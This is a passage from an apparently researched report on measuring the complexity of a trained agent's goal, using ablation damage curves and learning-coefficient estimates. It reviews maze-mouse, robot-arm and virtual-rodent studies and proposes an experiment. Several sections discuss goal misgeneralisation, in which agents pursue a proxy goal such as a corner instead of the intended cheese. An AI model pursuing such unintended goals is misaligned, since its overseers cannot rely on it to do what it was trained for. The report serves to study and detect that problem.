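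The networks' measured volume shrank during training, so by this measure, too, they became more complex. The researchers then trained an image classifier to do well on its training pictures and badly on a separate set. After about 30,000 steps, its volume fell below that of a normally trained classifier. Earlier in training it had been larger, presumably because the conflicting aims slowed the network's learning. The final comparison, between networks with the same architecture, supports the link between small volumes and solutions that work poorly on new data.

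But the volume changed with the tolerance as if λ were half the number of weights, or about 15 million for this Pythia model, whereas Urdshals and colleagues' estimates for the Pythia models were in the hundreds. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference arises because they measured changes in the predictions instead of the loss, or because their weighting cuts off very flat directions. Measured complexity rises during training with both methods, but their estimates of how quickly volume shrinks as the tolerance is reduced differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. For now, the direction of a change in these measures is therefore more trustworthy than any single value.

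### Simple without being short

Even a perfect estimate of λ would not measure complexity in the everyday sense of how long a description has to be. *Simple versus Short* (Murfet, 2024) showed this with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols according to a table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other by reading that machine's rules from a tape. Murfet, who also worked on both studies that estimate λ, imagined a universal machine that sometimes misreads those rules.

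Suppose a machine misreads one particular symbol of its program with a small probability t, independently each time it reads that symbol. The exact program is then the point t = 0 in a continuous space, so it has a learning coefficient. If one misreading is enough to spoil the output, the chance of a wrong output grows in proportion to t, and the loss in proportion to t². If the program always survives one misreading but can fail after two, the chance grows as t² and the loss as t⁴. The symbol therefore contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient in the first case, but only 1/4 in the second.

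Murfet originally calculated that a symbol that survives s misreadings adds at most 1/(s + 2) to λ, or 1/3 for one misreading. Murfet and Troiani (2025) lowered this limit to 1/(2(s + 1)) in *Programs as Singularities*, or 1/4 for one misreading. More generally, if there are d possible errors and a program can correct any s of them, λ is at most d/(2(s + 1)). A program with 100 unprotected symbols could therefore have a λ as high as 50, while one with 150 symbols that can correct any single error has a λ of at most 37.5. If the shorter program reaches its limit, the longer one is simpler by this measure.

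One way to protect a program is to run it three times and take a majority vote. If each run reads the symbol once and fails 1% of the time by misreading it, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time. But the vote needs extra code, and an error in that code can also make the result wrong. Murfet and Troiani therefore specify which errors can occur, because if any error were possible, a misreading at the last step could change the output with no chance of correction. Their lower limit applies only to the errors they allow, so it doesn't establish that adding a vote lowers the λ of the whole program.

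Earlier in this report, backups were a source of error in damage tests because they could make a complex behaviour look simple, whereas in Murfet's sense, robustness is part of what simplicity means. But λ still treats some backups differently from an ablation test. Suppose a function has two separate copies that fail with probabilities t₁ and t₂, and the function is lost only if both fail. The loss is then (t₁t₂)², which has the same cross-shaped set of solutions as the two-weight network above. The pair contributes 1/2 to λ, the same as a single unprotected copy, so adding the second copy leaves λ unchanged.

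The table applies this to the three imaginary behaviours from the start of the report.

| How the behaviour uses neurons | Survival at 5% damage | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 functions, one copy each | 60% | 5 |
| 100 functions, one copy each | 0.6% | 50 |
| 100 functions, two copies each | 78% | 50 |

The behaviour with 200 neurons looks the simplest under random ablation at 5%. The learning coefficient ranks it the same as the other behaviour with 100 functions, because the copies affect only the multiplicity. Real neurons don't have separate probabilities of failure, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that tolerance of ablation and λ can rank behaviours differently even when both are easy to calculate.

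The opposite mismatch is also possible, because protection that lowers λ may be useless against a random reset. Murfet's machine draws its reading errors anew each time it reads a symbol, as dropout draws a new mask at every step, whereas a reset is permanent. If a reset overwrites the symbol, all three runs read the same wrong value, and the majority vote returns it.

Researchers don't yet know whether training favours error correction at all. Murfet suggests backup heads in transformers as a possible example, but his argument is about Bayesian learning, and how that relates to neural network training is not yet well understood. He also speculates that an agent with effective control of its environment could correct its own errors as it goes, which might allow a simpler policy. Such an agent wouldn't need every step to be exact. If he is right, a goal-directed policy could be robust because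 the agent keeps checking its progress, however long or short the goal's description is.

### Small changes and resets

The learning coefficient λ depends on the architecture as well as the function it implements. If one network outputs its parameter t and another outputs t², both give the right answer of 0 when t = 0. Their behaviour is then identical, but under squared error λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second. A comparison between two goals therefore needs the same architecture for both, as the ResNet experiments suggested for damage curves.

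Tolerance of damage also depends on the data. Murfet and Troiani analysed a small program that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. There are 30 ways to misread a single entry of its rules. When the program runs for two steps on the six possible strings of one or two letters, 24 of these misreadings can never change the answer if they happen only once. Some of the entries concern situations that never arise, such as starting on a blank square, but different inputs could make them necessary. Similarly, a network weight that matters only in situations missing from the data adds nothing to λ.

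The remaining difficulty is that the volume law holds as the tolerance approaches zero, while resetting a neuron can change its weights by as much as their own size. The table compares a loss of t² with a loss of 10,000t⁴, which has a lower λ but rises much more steeply away from its minimum.

| Change in the weight | Loss t² (λ = 1/2) | Loss 10,000t⁴ (λ = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |
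| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

The network with the lower λ is more robust to changes below 0.01 but more fragile to changes above it, and a reset may well be that large. Lucius Bushnaq made a related point about Hebbar's count of free directions. Directions that aren't flat can be extremely steep or almost as wide as the range of plausible weights, and that difference can have a huge effect on the volume.

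Measures based on small and large changes sometimes agree. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) tracked the attention heads of a small transformer during training, using a version of λ that can vary the weights of one head at a time. At the end of training, this coefficient ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the damage from resample ablation, which replaces a head's whole output. The choice of ablation mattered somewhat, since one head's importance peaked partway through training under zero ablation but not under the other methods. All the heads came from one network and were tested with one set of data, so differences in architecture or data could not distort the ranking. Comparing two behaviours of a single agent would have part of the same advantage, if the experimenter scores both on the same situations.

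## Testing the goal of a trained agent

An agent that can no longer jump because its network was damaged will fail a CoinRun level whatever its goal is. A damage test that scores only success therefore measures everything the agent needs to succeed, and the goal may be a small part of that.

Suppose an agent needs 500 neurons to see and move, plus 20 more for a simple goal or 80 more for a complex one. At 0.1% damage, the agent with the simple goal succeeds with 59% of masks and the agent with the complex goal with 56%, so the difference is easy to miss. But 61% of masks spare all 500 shared neurons, and with those masks the first agent fails 2% of the time and the second 8%. Heavier damage hides this difference, because at 1% damage fewer than one mask in a hundred spares all the shared neurons.

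Each mask needs two scores, one for whether the agent can still act and one for which goal it pursues when it can. The second score requires levels in which the candidate goals lead to different actions.

### Levels that separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels. In its example, a mouse's true goal is to reach some cheese, but training might instead instil the proxy goal of reaching the top-left corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in that corner. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount.

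That definition suits training, where what matters is whether a level could ever penalise the wrong goal. It is too weak for a damage test, because a mouse heading for the corner may happen to run over the cheese. A tester needs levels in which no efficient route achieves both goals.

Brown and Young scored their maze agents in a way that would suit a damage test. For each of 276 pairs of objects, they put both objects in a maze, ran the agent 100 times, and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. If damage makes an agent more likely to reach neither object but doesn't change which one it tends to reach first, the agent has probably lost skill. If it reaches objects as often as before but picks different ones, the damage has changed what it pursues. The agent may also be wandering at random and bumping into objects, so the tester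 should also record how long it takes to reach one.

Brown and Young also summarised each agent's choices by giving every object a score. The probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the rest. Refitting the scores after damage would help to distinguish a noisier agent from one with a new goal. If A leads B by 2 points, the agent chooses A 88% of the time. If noise halved all the differences, this would fall to 73% but the ranking would stay the same, whereas a new goal would change the ranking.

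Loss of skill can look like a change of goal when an agent chooses between two objects at different distances. Suppose the agent heads for each object half the time, and damage to its network gives it a 5% chance of getting stuck at each step. If one object is 5 steps away and the other is 15, the agent reaches the nearer one in 77% of attempts and the farther one in 46%. Of the runs that end at an object, 63% now end at the nearer one, although the agent still heads for each equally often.

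In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) scored the agent on a single move. Their mazes have no loops, so there is only one route to any place, and many have one "decision square" where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. A tester can place the agent on that square and record its next move. The agent still has to work out which branch leads where, but getting stuck later doesn't affect the score.

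### Damaged robots

Early ablation experiments on agents did not separate goals from skills. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, trained a network five times to guide a metal loop along a curving wire without touching it. They divided the neurons of the second-to-last layer into ten groups and silenced one group at a time. Silencing each group shifted the robot's movement in a consistent direction, whatever the input image showed, but never removed any movement completely. These findings concern motor control, and because the robot had only one task, the experiment could not have revealed a different goal.

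Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, tested agents that controlled one of two simulated robot arms, Fetch or Jaco. Each agent saw the arm through a camera and had to bring the arm's hand within 10 centimetres of a red ball. Some agents also received the positions and speeds of the joints, and some trained with domain randomisation, which keeps changing the colours and textures of everything except the target. There were eight combinations: each robot, with or without joint data, and with or without domain randomisation. For each combination, the researchers trained five agents and ablated the best one, zeroing every channel of its two convolutional layers in turn.

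These ablations barely harmed the Fetch agents but harmed the Jaco agents to varying degrees. Dai and colleagues suggest that Jaco's harder task could explain the difference. Fetch's targets lie on a table and its agent sets the position of the hand directly, whereas Jaco's targets can be anywhere in a three-dimensional space and its agent sets the speeds of six joints. The goal is the same for both arms, to touch the ball, so any extra complexity is in the skill. The result therefore may not support the 2022 prediction, although it seems to at first. The arms also look different on camera, and one agent per combination is too few to rule out chance.

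A few channels in the first layer mattered much more than the others. One of them looked dead because the researchers could find no clear pattern that activated it, but zeroing it lowered success from 81% to 72%. Zeroing a channel sometimes improved an agent's performance in conditions that the agent had not trained on.

Dai and colleagues had expected randomised visuals to make the networks more redundant, so that losing a channel would matter less. The results did not support this. With noise added to the pictures, agents trained on randomised visuals scored higher before ablation, but their scores varied just as much from one ablation to the next. The results also do not show whether the Fetch agents' channels had backups or were idle.

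They also reset single layers to weights saved earlier in training, following Zhang and colleagues. Agents generally tolerated this in later layers if the weights were saved after the first few rounds of training, and the Fetch agents tolerated even a reset of the output layer to its starting weights. Agents trained on randomised visuals tolerated resets to early weights less well, which suggests that their layers kept learning for longer. Nearly all the agents tolerated a full reset of the recurrent layer, which carries information from one moment to the next.

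Many of the agents got much worse when Dai and colleagues froze the recurrent layer's state at its average value, which suggests that those agents did need a memory, despite the previous result. The table shows success rates before and after freezing, averaged over all the agents of each kind.

| Robot and training visuals | Without joint sensing | With joint sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch, fixed | 100% → 99% | 100% → 99% |
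| Fetch, randomised | 98% → 66% | 100% → 84% |
| Jaco, fixed | 100% → 92% | 100% → 94% |
| Jaco, randomised | 65% → 42% | 99% → 75% |

The two results are compatible because a recurrent layer with random weights already carries some information forward, and the rest of the network can learn to use it. Resetting the layer removes only what training added, while freezing it removes the memory itself. A researcher who ran only the reset would have concluded that these agents hardly used the layer.

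Dai and colleagues put a red cube next to the red ball, which could separate the goal of reaching the ball from the goal of reaching something red. Fetch agents with joint sensing and fixed visuals then succeeded only 24% of the time, and the researchers infer that these agents relied mainly on colour. However, the success rate doesn't show whether the arm went to the cube or failed in some other way, and the researchers ablated channels only in scenes without the cube. Ablating channels with the cube present and recording which object the hand reached would have tested the agents' goal.

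### The virtual rodent

One experiment separated movement from its target, at least roughly. In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained a network to control a simulated rat in four tasks. In one, the rat has to touch an orb with a forepaw and touch it again 800 milliseconds later. The network has a core, which learns to predict reward, and policy layers, which turn the core's output and sensory input into movement.

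Merel and colleagues picked neurons whose activity changed most during a particular movement, such as a spinning jump that one rat used to reach the orb. Between the first touch and the second, they held those neurons at their average values. Silencing 64 of the 128 neurons in the last policy layer disrupted the jump. When they silenced neurons in the core, the rat could still jump but sometimes missed the orb.

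Both kinds of damage would have counted as failures if Merel and colleagues had scored only successful touches, but watching the movement showed that the agent failed in different ways. The evidence is thin, though, since it comes from two trained networks and the clearest cases are single trials on video. The researchers also built the network with separate parts for predicting reward and for moving, so a network without that division might not fail in such distinct ways. Missing an orb also doesn't show that the agent was pursuing something else, because the core may have supplied the orb's position or the timing of the jump rather than a goal.

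### The mouse and the cheese

The agent that Mini and colleagues studied is a better subject because it has at least two goals. Langosco and colleagues had trained it on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula using three distances, including the distance from the decision square to the cheese, predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close by. Since the agent has no single goal that damage could destroy, a test has to measure whether damage changes how often it pursues each one.

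Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, whose activity marked the position of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The second case is a useful control because it also inserts activations from another maze but keeps the information about the cheese correct. The gap between 40% and 11% is therefore a fair measure of how much that information matters.

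Raising a single activation, out of 32,768 at that point in the network, could also steer the mouse. The mouse then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still. Other parts of the network must therefore also carry the cheese's position, and damaging the 11 channels would leave those parts intact.

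It is easy to mistake a change in an agent's movement for a change in its goal. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the same network, found a channel in the last convolutional layer that makes the mouse go up. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, zeroing this channel raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The mouse may have become keener on cheese, or it may only have become less inclined to go up, which is rarely useful when the cheese is at the bottom. Repeating the test with the cheese above the mouse would help to distinguish these explanations, because a mouse that had become keener on cheese should find it more often there too.

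Zeroing 16 channels together greatly changed the mouse's movements in one maze, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. The study adds that zero is a poor replacement value for some of these channels. One normally ranges from about 20 to 55, so zeroing it inserts a value that the network never otherwise produces.

### A short pointer to a complex concept

The 11 channels represent where the cheese is, not a goal of reaching it. When Mini and colleagues inserted activations that represented cheese far from the corner, the mouse ignored it, just as it tends to ignore real cheese there. Something later in the network determines whether the cheese attracts the mouse.

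An agent's goal may need only a few neurons if it refers to a concept the network has already learned with many, just as "fetch the cheese" is a short instruction to anyone who knows what cheese is. Suppose recognising cheese takes 300 necessary neurons and the link from recognition to approach takes five. If each neuron has a 1% chance of being ablated, the link stays intact under 95% of random masks, but recognition stays intact under only 5%. Nearly every failure to pursue the cheese then comes from a failure to recognise it. An agent trained to avoid cheese would need the same 300 neurons and perhaps a similar link, so its damage curve would look much the same despite the opposite goal.

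StefanHex and Julian_R could reply that the concept is part of the goal's complexity. If an agent would never have learned to recognise coins without a reward for collecting them, the goal accounts for all the weights that recognition requires. This reply is reasonable for a network trained from scratch on one task. But if the agent needs the concept anyway, perhaps because coins also block its path, the goal adds only the link to it. The same goal could therefore count as complex in one network and simple in another. Researchers have to specify whether a test measures everything a goal uses or only what the goal adds.

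The single-activation edit is some evidence for the pointer view, since changing one number changed the mouse's destination without impairing its ability to navigate. But the edit worked only partially, and it redirected the mouse by altering its perception of the cheese, so it didn't isolate the link between perceiving cheese and pursuing it.

### Learning coefficients for agents

The learning coefficient λ offers a way to compare goals without ablation. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended it to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between an agent's expected reward and the best it could achieve. If a policy has a low λ, its weights can vary in many ways before its regret rises much.

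They proved that, under certain conditions, the trade-off between accuracy and λ from the description-length argument also holds for an idealised Bayesian learner in this setting. The learner can at first prefer a simpler policy that earns less, then switch to a more complex one after enough runs.

Elliott and colleagues then looked for this pattern in ordinary training, using a mouse in an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of runs and in a random place in the rest. Training went through stages, with long plateaus and sudden improvements. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the λ estimates for 25 agents.

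| Stage | What the mouse does | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 ± 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 ± 47 |
| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 329 ± 85 |

This is the closest anyone has come to measuring what StefanHex and Julian_R had in mind. The mouse learns "go to the corner", which has a lower λ, before it learns "go to the cheese". If training had stopped at the second stage, the mouse would have pursued the wrong goal. Elliott and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation is arguably a case of training settling on a simpler solution in this way.

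However, the estimates reflect more than the goal. In the first stage the mouse doesn't respond to what it sees, whereas in the third it has to locate itself and the cheese, so much of the rise in λ may come from perception. The estimates also fell gradually during the third stage, while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Two agents with the same goal and behaviour can therefore differ in λ, because λ depends on how the weights implement the policy. Elliott and colleagues propose estimating λ for individual layers, which might help to separate the layers used for perception from those used to choose actions.

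They did not damage their agents. No published study seems to have run the experiment proposed in 2022, which would train agents on simple and complex goals and compare how much random damage each goal survives.

### A design for the missing experiment

Brown and Young's mazes would suit this test because their objects vary in colour and shape, which lets a researcher set goals of increasing complexity. The simplest goal could be to reach red objects, the second to reach red crosses, which depends on two features, and the third to reach red crosses or blue rings, which depends on four. All the agents would have the same architecture, train without dropout and see the same mazes and objects, and only the rewarded objects would differ. Each goal needs at least ten agents with different random starting weights. The colours and shapes should rotate among those agents, because Brown and Young's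 agents usually favoured shape over colour, and some shapes and colours over others.

The researcher must also make sure the agents learn the intended goals. An agent rewarded for reaching red crosses may learn to pursue anything red unless training includes red rings as decoys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a few levels with decoys may not be enough. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and training accepts any agent whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. If decoys appear in at most 1% of levels, an agent that pursues anything red can still pass. The researcher should therefore make decoys common and test each agent on new pairs of objects to confirm its goal before damaging its network.

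To deal with the pointer problem, every agent should learn two further tasks. One is to name each object's colour and shape through a separate output, so that all the agents need the same concepts whatever their goal. The other is to reach a plain exit in mazes without objects, which tests movement. The researcher then records three scores under each mask.

| Reaches the exit | Names the objects | Chooses the right object | Likely meaning |
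|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | The agent can't move properly, so the mask says little about its goal |
| Yes | No | No | The agent has lost the concept |
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent has lost the link between concept and choice |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The goal has survived |

Only the third row isolates the goal, and it does so imperfectly, because the naming output might use different neurons from those that guide the choice. Training a second set of agents without the naming task would show how much the concepts add to a goal's fragility.

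The agents must be equally skilled before they are damaged. The researcher should match both their success rates and their probabilities of choosing the right branch at the decision squares, because an agent that chooses it with a probability of 0.99 can withstand more damage than one that chooses it with a probability of 0.7. A complex goal will probably take longer to learn, and longer training may make a network more fragile. Saving copies throughout training would allow the researcher to compare the agents once at equal skill and once at equal training time. If their fragility differs in only one of these comparisons, training is a more likely explanation than the complexity of the goal.

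Fixed masks that ablate 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10% of neurons would cover both light and heavy damage. Each mask should ablate the same number of neurons in each layer for every agent, replacing their activations with their averages. The lightest masks matter most, as the example of 500 shared neurons showed. If the three goals needed 20, 40 and 80 neurons of their own, then among masks that spare everything else the agent needs, they would fail under about 2%, 4% and 8% at 0.1% damage, and under 6%, 11% and 21% at 0.3%. Detecting such small differences takes about 2,000 masks per level.

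This test is practical if the researcher scores single moves instead of complete runs. Thirty agents, five levels and 2,000 masks make 300,000 damaged networks. Testing each one at 100 decision squares and 100 positions in the exit mazes takes 60 million evaluations. By comparison, training the agents would take 90 million steps, even without the extra tasks, if each agent had one training stage of 3 million steps, the length of each stage in Brown and Young's experiment. The researcher could use complete runs with a sample of the masks to check that the single moves reflect what the agents go on to do.

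To guard against known errors, the researcher could repeat the test by shuffling a share of the weights within each layer instead of silencing neurons. This would show whether the ranking of the goals depends on the kind of damage. The researcher could also use joint ablation to look for backups, by removing the neurons whose loss most affects an agent's choices, ranking the remaining neurons again, and seeing which have become more important. Measuring how quickly failures grow under light damage would provide a second check for copies.

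The 2022 prediction would gain support if agents with more complex goals lost them under lighter damage than agents with simpler goals, while still being able to reach the exit and name the objects. This order should hold for both kinds of damage, whether the agents are matched on skill or on training time. Estimates of λ that put the goals in the same order would add support, because they would connect fragility to solution volume, as StefanHex and Julian_R proposed.

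If joint ablation found no backups, and the goals were equally fragile or the simple one broke first, that would count against the prediction. If the complex goals survived better because they had more backups, they might still use more neurons, as the prediction assumes, but tolerance of damage would be the wrong way to detect it. A difference that appeared only in agents without the naming task would favour the pointer account, in which the damage test mostly measures concepts.

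The variation among agents with the same goal matters as much as the averages, because StefanHex and Julian_R wanted to learn something about an agent whose goal nobody knows. If the damage curves of ten agents trained to reach red crosses differ from one another more than they differ, on average, from the curves of agents trained to reach anything red, we could learn almost nothing about how complex an agent's goal is from its curve.
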